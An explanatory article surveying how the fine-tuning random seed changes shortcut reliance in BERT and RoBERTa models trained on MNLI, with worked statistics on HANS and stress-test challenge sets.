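# How much the random seed changes shortcut reliance in fine-tuned language inference models

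## Inference tests, shortcuts and what a random seed changes

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). Since about 2018, most models for the task have been trained in two stages. Researchers first train a language model on a large body of unlabelled text, then train it further on sentence pairs that carry one of the three labels. The second stage involves some chance, which a random seed controls. Models that differ only in this seed reach nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy can differ widely on tests built to expose shortcuts. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 such models, whose accuracy on one simple type of sentence pair ranged from 0% to 66%.

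### The task and its main dataset

These three pairs come from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI), on which researchers trained most of the models discussed here.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | neutral |

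The last pair is neutral because the speaker might rent a flat.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MNLI by showing paid crowdworkers a line from an existing text and asking them to write three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the line, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This method yields the three labels in equal numbers. The crowdworkers probably wrote the hypotheses quickly.

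The MNLI training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. Half of the development and test pairs come from the same five genres (the "matched" half) and half from five others. Four more workers relabelled each of these pairs, and the majority vote became the official label. Individual workers agreed with it 88.7% of the time. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data. For MNLI, this is usually measured on the matched development set, since the test labels are not public.

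### Fine-tuning, and what its seed changes

Most of the early studies use BERT, which Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them and trained the network to predict the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The weights saved after pretraining are called a checkpoint. BERT-base has 110 million weights and BERT-large has 340 million.

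To fine-tune the checkpoint for inference, a researcher feeds in the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a special marker in front. The network turns that marker into a vector C, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. A new layer on top, the classifier, multiplies C by a matrix W with one row for each label. This gives one score per label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With three labels, the classifier has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, or about 0.002% of the model. Only these weights start from scratch. Training then adjusts all the model's weights, usually over three passes through the data.

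A run is one complete fine-tuning of a checkpoint with one seed. The fine-tuning seed fixes the classifier's starting values and the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) drew the starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the network's internal values at each training step, typically a tenth, adds more randomness unless the code fixes it separately.

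Runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share the same pretrained weights, training examples, architecture, learning rate and number of passes over the data. Changing the pretraining seed is a much bigger intervention. That seed determines the initial weights and the data order for pretraining, so each new seed requires pretraining another model.

The classifier's random initial weights and the order of the training data can each change a fine-tuned model's accuracy. Dodge and colleagues crossed 25 classifier seeds with 25 data-order seeds, giving 625 runs of BERT-large on each of three small datasets. On RTE, an inference dataset with 2,500 training pairs, the standard deviation of accuracy over all runs was 6.9 percentage points. Fixing either seed alone barely reduced this spread, to an average of 6.6 points with the classifier seed fixed and 6.7 with the data order fixed.

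However, much of the spread on small datasets comes from runs that fail. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced many of these failures to a correction step missing from the usual optimiser. Without it, 48% of their RTE runs stayed below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The omission mainly distorts the early training steps, and MNLI is large enough that most training happens after the distortion has faded. Fine-tuning on MNLI is therefore fairly stable, and the differences that matter here are among models that all trained successfully.

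### Why shortcuts work on MNLI

A shortcut is a rule that often gives the right label without using the sentences' meaning. MNLI contains several, largely because of how the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 53.9% accuracy on the matched test set, where always choosing the most common label gives 35.4%. Nobody can judge an inference without the premise, so the wording of the hypotheses must correlate with the labels.

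Negation is one clue to the label. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are disproportionately common in contradictions. Entailments rarely contain them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes an MNLI training split of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 are entailments containing one of these words.

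Word overlap, by contrast, is a cue for entailment. The lexical-overlap heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs to which this rule applies and found that it gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261. The 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could learn those as a separate negation pattern while keeping the overlap rule.

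Counterexamples are also too rare for ordinary testing to reveal the problem. The 261 in the training set make up 0.07% of it. At the same rate, the matched development set of 9,815 labelled pairs would contain six or seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of in-distribution accuracy.

A pattern in the data doesn't prove that a trained model uses it, so its use has to be measured on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for BERT and for RoBERTa, a BERT variant with far more pretraining data. They had one language model propose surface patterns in MNLI, kept ten that correlated with a label, and had another rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten,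 including the old overlap and negation shortcuts, and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts on all three seeds. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it correlated very strongly with its label (an odds ratio of about 10).

### HANS

A challenge set is a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen created HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known challenge set for inference. It targets three rules, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

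| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
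| Constituent: a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

For each heuristic, the designers wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30 subcases and 30,000 examples. They kept the categories separate, so no lexical-overlap example is also a subsequence example. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, to stop a model from relying on common sense about who does what to whom.

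HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is unclear for many of its sentence pairs. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" may contradict "The actor helped the judge" or be neutral towards it. A model fine-tuned on MNLI outputs three labels, and the scorer takes the most probable one and counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Chance accuracy is 50%.

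A model that always applies the lexical-overlap heuristic labels all 30,000 HANS examples "entailment", because every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. It scores 100% on the heuristic-consistent half and 0% on the inconsistent half. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so that figure alone can't distinguish it from random guessing. Accuracy on the inconsistent half is more informative, but accuracy on the consistent half is also needed to rule out a model that merely avoids the entailment label.

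The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019, including BERT, came close to this extreme. They were nearly perfect on the consistent half and mostly scored under 10% on the other. BERT scored 39% on one lexical-overlap subcase, sentences with "and", but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Among humans, crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were probably not using the heuristics.

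The procedure is still used on newer models than those it was made for. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) describes a classifier built on Llama-2-7B, which is about sixty times the size of BERT-base. The classifier was fine-tuned on MNLI and scored on HANS with the same merged label.

### The stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) made most of the tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by altering ordinary MNLI examples, whereas HANS consists of new sentences made from templates. For the word-overlap set, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the development set. For the negation set, they added "and false is not true". Both phrases are always true, so adding them does not change the correct label. Both sets still use all three labels, so guessing gives 33%.

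The tested models predate BERT, and all did much worse. The strongest fell from 74.2% on the ordinary matched set to 47.2% on word overlap and 39.5% on negation.

A low score on the word-overlap set shows that a few irrelevant words can make the model answer wrongly. The added phrase lowers the overlap between the sentences, and the models then chose "neutral" too often. For InferSent, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 35% of all errors to 86%. This suggests that the models treat overlap as a sign of entailment and lack of overlap as a sign against it. It does not show that they would accept "The doctor paid the actor" in the HANS example, because the test adds no cases where the words overlap completely but there is no entailment.

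The negation set is even easier to misread. A model that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when "not" is added. Naik and colleagues found no increase in that error, although accuracy fell by about 23 points on average. The extra mistakes were again "neutral" answers, which they attributed to the added words in general rather than to the "not". A low score on this set is therefore not evidence of a negation shortcut until someone checks which wrong label the model chose.

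High scores also need careful interpretation. One simple model trained on examples with the negation phrase adapted to little beyond that phrase. It scored 68.9% on the negation set but only 49.0% when the phrase was changed to "green is not red".

### Mean and spread over repeated runs

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one checkpoint five times, changing only the seed, and gets these invented accuracies, in percent:

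| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 84.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 0.16 |
| HANS, heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap | 24 | 46 | 20 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 10 |

The mean is the sum divided by five. The between-run standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from it. With n runs, accuracies a₁ to aₙ and mean ā, it is

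s = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

In the HANS row, the distances from the mean are −6, 16, −10, 2 and −2. Their squares add up to 400. Dividing by n − 1, which is 4, gives 100, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 10. Some researchers divide by n instead, which would give 8.9 here, so with few runs it is worth checking which formula a study used.

Real runs show this kind of contrast, though its size depends on the test. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models with ten seeds and found that results were steady on MNLI but scattered on HANS and some of the stress tests. More recently, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base with a method meant to weaken shortcuts and reported a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.31 points on MNLI and 4.08 on HANS as a whole.

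Models fine-tuned with different seeds can have similar accuracy but answer individual questions differently. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on a range of tasks, though not on MNLI. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by about a quarter of a point, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. They also cite Steven Bethard's survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

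A single run can't show how much results vary between seeds. If someone fine-tunes a small model once and gets 24% on the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples, then fine-tunes a larger model once and gets 46%, the 22-point difference could come from the seed rather than the model's size. Runs 1 and 2 in the table also differ by 22 points, and they started from the same checkpoint.

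## Results on lexical overlap from one model fine-tuned many times

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint on MNLI 100 times to measure how much a challenge-set score depends on the random seed. Earlier studies with dozens of runs or more had used small artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues first released their results in 2019 and published them at a workshop in November 2020, so the model they tested is now several generations old.

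The checkpoint was bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. Each run made three passes over the MNLI training set, using the code Google released with BERT. Only the fine-tuning seed differed between runs. It changed the classifier's starting weights and the data order together, so the results can't show which mattered more.

### Agreement on ordinary test data

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched development set. On average, two runs predicted the same label for 93.1% of the examples.

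Two typical runs still disagree on about 680 of the 9,815 examples. The best and worst runs differ by only about 120 correct answers, so most of the disagreements must cancel out, with each run right on some examples that the other gets wrong.

Every run got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong, which together make up 72% of the set. A run with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 errors, so roughly a third of its errors are common to all runs.

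Some of those 526 examples have doubtful official labels, and others require counting or world knowledge. At least one involves word overlap: its premise says that a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses, and none of the 100 runs labelled it a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues take such cases as further evidence that the models had adopted the lexical-overlap heuristic.

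### Accuracy on HANS

The runs differed much more on HANS, mainly in one of its six categories. The table gives accuracy in percent over the 100 runs.

| HANS category | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, heuristic right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence, heuristic right | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent, heuristic right | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
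| Lexical overlap, heuristic wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, heuristic wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, heuristic wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

One run was right on 5% of the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples and another on 55%, although their MNLI scores differed by at most 1.2 points. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training has many equally good end points and that the seed determines which one a run reaches.

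This category contains five subcases. In each example below, the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Subcase | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
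| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Runs that do well on one of these subcases tend to do well on the others. The standard deviations imply this. If the five scores varied independently from run to run, the standard deviation of their average would be

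√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 ≈ 6 points.

If they rose and fell in perfect step, it would be

(17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1) / 5 = 13 points.

The actual figure for the category is 12, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.8. The seed therefore seems to affect a general tendency that matters for all these sentence types except passives, rather than making one run better at relative clauses and another better at conjunctions. Scores on passives barely change.

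### Subcases that look stable because every run fails

All 100 runs fail the passive subcase, with an average accuracy of 1%. Its standard deviation of 1 point is the smallest of the five subcases, but only because the average is so close to zero, the lowest possible accuracy, that runs have little room to differ.

The same floor effect appears throughout the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS. Six of its 15 subcases have mean accuracies between 0% and 6%, with standard deviations of 2 points or less. For example, almost every run wrongly predicted that "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" entails "The doctors resigned". The other half has a matching ceiling effect, with most scores close to 100%.

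Subcases with very low accuracy can also hide variation elsewhere in their category. Accuracy on the constituent category ranged only from 3% to 24% across runs, but accuracy on one of its five subcases ranged from 14% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. This subcase contains sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail "The senators ran". Two of the other four subcases have mean accuracies that round to 0%, which lowers the category's average and spread.

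A small standard deviation is therefore evidence that the model behaves consistently, but it may be consistently relying on the heuristic. A small deviation is little evidence of whether the model would stay consistent once it began to get some of the examples right.

### Why the HANS total hides the spread

Many papers report only one number for HANS. The six categories are the same size, so this total is the plain average of the six category scores:

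T = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆) / 6

Heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap makes up a sixth of HANS, so a run that scores 12 points above average on it and average on everything else has a total only 2 points above average. The 50-point gap between the best and worst runs in that category would change the total by just 8.3 points. A single subcase is a thirtieth of HANS, so the 66-point range on subject-object swap would change the total by 2.2 points.

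The other five categories also vary a little. Repeating the earlier calculation with all six standard deviations from the table gives a standard deviation for the total of about 2.1 points if the categories vary independently, and 3.3 if they are perfectly correlated.

More recent runs also varied much less on the HANS total than on lexical overlap. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT-base with three seeds, before applying any method to weaken shortcuts. The standard deviation was 9.78 points on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap and 1.65 on the HANS total. The total is the average of six equally sized categories, so this one category could contribute 1.63 points (9.78 divided by six), which is nearly all the variation in the total.

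Dilution also shrinks real differences between models. If a new model gains 24 points on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap and nothing elsewhere, its total rises by only 4. Comparing that 4-point gain with the total's between-run standard deviation is therefore roughly sound. But a standard deviation of 2 points on the total does not mean that the seed hardly matters.

Two models' totals can also vary by similar amounts when the variation comes from different categories. Ravuru and Srivastava's three RoBERTa runs had a standard deviation of 1.44 on the total, close to BERT's 1.65. But RoBERTa's variation came from all three heuristic-inconsistent categories, which had standard deviations of 5.5, 6.7 and 4.4 points.

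### A repeat with newer software

The averages from the 100 runs may depend on incidental details such as software versions. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned the same checkpoint with ten seeds, using the same settings but newer software. (Junghyun Min also worked on the 100 runs.) Accuracy on MNLI was again 84%, but average accuracy across all of HANS was 52%, compared with 57% for the 100 runs.

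Seeds alone are unlikely to explain a 5-point gap, because if the total varies by 2 or 3 points between single runs, an average over ten runs should vary by less than 1. Min and colleagues report that their models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples. Together with the 52% total, this implies about 7% accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent half, where the 100 runs averaged 15%. Min and colleagues mention that changes in software and hardware may have slightly altered the trained weights, and they found that training for more than ten passes over the data instead of three raised HANS scores significantly.

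Newer models do much better on this test. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS from a prompt alone, with no fine-tuning.

### Thirty runs of RoBERTa

In the master's thesis *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) asked whether a better-pretrained model would also be less sensitive to the seed. Diender fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI 30 times and compared the results with the published outputs of the 100 BERT runs. The table shows means for the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap subcases, with standard deviations in brackets.

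| Subcase | BERT, 100 runs | RoBERTa, 30 runs | RoBERTa, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 (17) | 91 (6) | 67 to 99 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 (18) | 83 (5) | 67 to 90 |
| Relative clause | 33 (14) | 77 (6) | 57 to 86 |
| Conjunction | 45 (15) | 67 (8) | 53 to 82 |
| Passive | 1 (1) | 18 (10) | 1 to 41 |

RoBERTa averages 67% accuracy over the five lexical overlap subcases, against BERT's 28%, though it leads by only 2 points on MNLI (86% against 84%). It also improves on BERT in the other two heuristic-inconsistent categories but still gets most examples wrong, averaging about 22% on subsequence and 27% on constituent examples.

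The effect on the spread is mixed. On subject-object swap, the standard deviation fell from 17 points to 6, but part of that fall is a ceiling effect, since the mean is now 91%. Conjunctions give a fairer comparison because both models score in the middle of the scale, and the standard deviation there fell from 15 to 8. On passives, BERT had seemed stable, but the standard deviation rose from 1 to 10 with a model that got some of them right.

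Diender also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much runs agree on individual examples. Kappa is 1 when all runs agree on every example and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On MNLI it was 0.76 for BERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa was less consistent across runs despite being more accurate.

These kappa values seem to measure whether runs are right on the same examples, rather than whether they choose the same label. With three about equally common labels, chance agreement is a third, so BERT's 93.1% agreement on labels would give a kappa of (0.931 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.90, rather than 0.76. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, chance agreement at 84% accuracy is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. A kappa of 0.76 then means that only one of two BERT runs is right on about 6.5% of examples. The same calculation gives about 9% for RoBERTa. Diender's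 figures for shared errors fit this reading, as two BERT runs share about two-thirds of their errors and two RoBERTa runs share about half.

Although RoBERTa's runs are less consistent than BERT's in some cases, they agreed more on the heuristic-inconsistent subsequence and constituent examples. RoBERTa's kappa was about 0.87 on both, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for BERT.

Like McCoy and colleagues, Diender trained for three passes over the data, and kept the other training parameters in line with theirs. But the RoBERTa runs used a new script built on a different software library. They also ran on a mixture of graphics processors, which Diender names as a possible reason for the lower agreement. Diender did not fine-tune any BERT models with the new script, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference in kappa comes from RoBERTa itself.

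The difference in accuracy is much better supported. Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models for five passes with much larger batches, and RoBERTa again scored far higher than BERT on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap, at 81% against 10%. The size of the lead depends on the setup, since it was 71 points in their runs and 39 in Diender's comparison.

### Did some runs learn syntax?

Across the 100 BERT runs, the average score on the category as a whole was 28%, and the best run reached 55%. These scores don't support dividing the runs into those that learned grammar and those that learned a shortcut. Runs that had learned to track who does what to whom should score near 100% on these examples, and the rest should score near zero. Even the highest score on subject-object swap, 66%, is no better than a model would get by picking one of MNLI's three labels at random, since two of the three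 count as non-entailment.

Every run scored at least 93% on the lexical-overlap examples where "entailment" is correct, so the higher-scoring runs were not guessing. The run that scored 55% on the other examples answered "entailment" at least 93% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, so it must have used some information beyond the overlap. The run that scored 5% answered "entailment" 95% of the time when it was wrong, so it almost always followed the heuristic.

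Passives show how limited that information was. All runs scored at least 99% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the answer is "entailment". When the hypothesis reversed the roles, none scored above 4%. All runs, including those that rejected many of the active-voice swaps, almost always answered "entailment" regardless of who supported whom. The runs are better described as all having learned the heuristic but differing in how often something else overrides it.

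A follow-up experiment suggests that BERT already had much of the information it needed. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used the 100 runs as a baseline and fine-tuned new models on MNLI plus a small number of extra examples. They made the most effective examples by using an MNLI hypothesis as the premise and swapping its subject and object to form a new hypothesis, labelled neutral. Accuracy on the subject-object swap subcase was 53% with 101 of these examples and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training set.

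Adding 1,215 examples also raised accuracy on sentence types that the examples did not cover, from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. So few examples could hardly have taught BERT these constructions from scratch. More likely, the checkpoint already represented them, and ordinary MNLI training did little to make the model use them. In that case, the seed partly determines how much of this existing knowledge the fine-tuned model uses.

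Passives were again the exception, reaching only 13%. However, accuracy fell on lexical-overlap examples where "entailment" is the right answer, so some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment".

Models may also score low on HANS because its sentences are unfamiliar. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned on MNLI scored 56.2% on non-entailment examples with high word overlap from HANS, and 93.6% on such examples from MNLI's development set. According to the paper, HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably".

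This may help explain the results on passives, but it is less convincing for "The artist mentioned the senators", which is a very simple sentence. The MNLI examples may also be easier for other reasons. Only 80% of the hypothesis words had to occur in the premise, so a single new word could reveal the answer. Negation could also reveal it, since it appears in about half of the MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

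### The limits of using one checkpoint

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the design isolates the effect of the fine-tuning seed well. The average for this checkpoint is also quite precise, with a standard error of 12 / √100, or 1.2 points, on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap. But this average applies only to one checkpoint under one set of training conditions. If Google had pretrained BERT again with a different seed, the average might have been 15% or 45%, and more fine-tuning runs from the original checkpoint could not show this.

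The uniform failure on passives could likewise be typical of models pretrained like BERT, or a quirk of this checkpoint that all 100 runs inherited. Because the runs share a checkpoint, they provide only one observation about pretraining. Diender's comparison also uses only one BERT checkpoint and one RoBERTa checkpoint. It shows that fine-tuning from the RoBERTa checkpoint gives better results on HANS, but not how much of the gain comes from RoBERTa's pretraining method and how much from chance variation between pretraining runs.

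McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the models might vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. A recent result from a very different setting is consistent with this. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on an artificial geometry task and found that the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed.

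## Negation and other challenge sets, and why template-built tests vary more

McCoy and colleagues tested their 100 BERT runs on one challenge set, HANS. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues used fewer runs but many more tests, and found that the seed matters far more on some challenge sets than on others. On the negation set, the seed has a modest effect on BERT-base.

### Ten runs each on twelve challenge sets

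Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned eight models ten times each, changing only the seed. Six were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a pretrained network from 2019. The other two were versions of ESIM, a design that predates BERT. The training data combined MNLI with the older Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which uses the same three labels. The 100 BERT runs used MNLI alone, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

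The researchers scored every run on three ordinary development sets and twelve challenge sets. These are some of the results for BERT-base, in percent:

| Test set | Examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 9,815 | 84.7 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 9,815 | 55.4 | 0.65 |
| Word overlap | 9,815 | 59.6 | 0.90 |
| HANS, all categories | 30,000 | 62.3 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 39.0 | 3.76 |

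The numerical-reasoning set belongs to the same collection as the negation and word-overlap sets. Naik and colleagues used rules to generate its pairs from arithmetic word problems. To make a contradiction, for example, they changed a number in the premise or put "more than" or "less than" in front of it.

On the negation set, two BERT-base runs typically differ by less than a point, and the average score is 29 points below the MNLI average. A single run is enough to show that BERT-base does badly on this set. The large models varied more, with standard deviations between 1.55 and 3.25 points. None of these figures includes variation from pretraining. The spread may not reflect reliance on the negation shortcut, because the added phrase can mislead a model for other reasons.

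The HANS figure is again a total, which understates the variation on lexical overlap.

### The "27 times" figure

Zhou and colleagues' introduction puts the largest variance on a challenge set at more than 27 times that on the standard development set. This is a ratio of standard deviations rather than variances, and it includes an adjustment for the size of the test set:

adjusted ratio = (s_test / s_MNLI) × √(N_test / N_MNLI)

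Here s is the standard deviation between runs and N is the number of examples. The largest adjusted ratio is 27, for RoBERTa-large on numerical reasoning. Its standard deviation was 5.25 points on that set and 0.17 on MNLI, a ratio of 31 before the adjustment, which lowers it because the numerical set has fewer examples than the MNLI set. For BERT-base, the adjusted ratios are about 14 on numerical reasoning, 11 on HANS, 3.7 on word overlap and 2.7 on negation.

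The adjustment is correct only if a model's answers to different examples vary independently from run to run, so that the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Answers on HANS are far from independent, and a version with a third of the examples would vary almost exactly as much. The adjustment still raises the HANS ratio from 6.3 to 11 because HANS is three times the size of the MNLI set. The unadjusted 6.3 is a better guide to how much more a HANS score varies between runs than an MNLI score does.

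### Why similar examples make a score vary

Suppose a test has 100 examples, and half of all runs get each example right. If the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is √(0.25 / 100), or 5 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out. If every run gets either all 100 right or all 100 wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points. Each answer is equally unpredictable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the correlation between answers.

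Zhou and colleagues separate these two influences. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy on N examples is then

Acc = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, so

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The part with Var(Cᵢ) is the independent variance. If a share p of runs get example i right, Var(Cᵢ) is p(1 − p), which is zero when all runs agree and at most 0.25. The rest is covariance, which is positive for a pair of examples when runs that get one right tend to get the other right too.

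The table gives the square roots of the total variance and of both its parts for BERT-base, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from these figures, as explained below.

| Test set | Examples | Total | Independent part | Covariance part | Equivalent number of independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1,100 |
| MNLI matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 5,500 |
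| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1,800 |
| Antonyms | 1,561 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 620 |
| Negation | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 670 |
| Word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 440 |
| Numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 60 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 130 |

EQUATE's natural part contains real-world texts with quantities. SNLI-hard contains only the SNLI test examples whose labels are hard to guess from annotation artefacts.

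The independent part of the variation is nearly the same on negation (0.17) as on MNLI (0.18). Almost all the extra variation on the negation, word-overlap, numerical and HANS sets comes from covariance.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this larger variation mainly to how researchers build challenge sets. They mapped the correlations between answers on HANS and found clear blocks of examples that changed together, which corresponded to the templates. They found no such blocks in MNLI.

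Their example of a closely linked pair is less convincing. In one item, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer." In the other, "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager." The covariance between the two items was 0.278, the highest value possible with ten runs, which means that the model got both right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. But HANS contains about 450 million pairs of examples, and with only ten runs many of them would match perfectly by chance.

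Comparing the sets gives stronger evidence. Naik and colleagues also generated the antonym set automatically, but they made each pair by replacing one word in an ordinary sentence. The set's 1,561 examples behave like about 620 independent ones, or 40%. The share is 7% for the negation set, which adds the same phrase to thousands of different sentences, and 0.4% for HANS, which repeats whole sentence structures. Repetition therefore seems to matter more than automatic construction itself. Difficulty may also contribute, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, since BERT-base is much less accurate on most of the sets with high covariance.

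The synthetic part of EQUATE had a spread of 3.47 points, but this adds little independent support because that part appears to consist mostly of the numerical-reasoning pairs that Naik and colleagues had already made.

### How many independent examples a test is worth

If v is the average variance of a single example, the independent variance is v/N. A test with n truly independent examples of the same kind would have a total variance of v/n. Setting v/n equal to the variance that Zhou and colleagues observed gives

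n = N × (independent variance / total variance)

For HANS, this is 30,000 × (0.10 / 1.51)², or roughly 130. For negation, it is 9,815 × (0.17 / 0.65)², or roughly 670.

Rounding the inputs to two decimals matters most for HANS. An independent part anywhere between 0.095 and 0.105 would appear as 0.10, so the answer could lie between about 120 and 145. The small number of runs adds much more uncertainty, because ten runs only roughly determine a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the HANS figure extends from about 40 to 280. The result is reliable as an order of magnitude, so HANS is about as stable from run to run as a test with a hundred or so independent examples.

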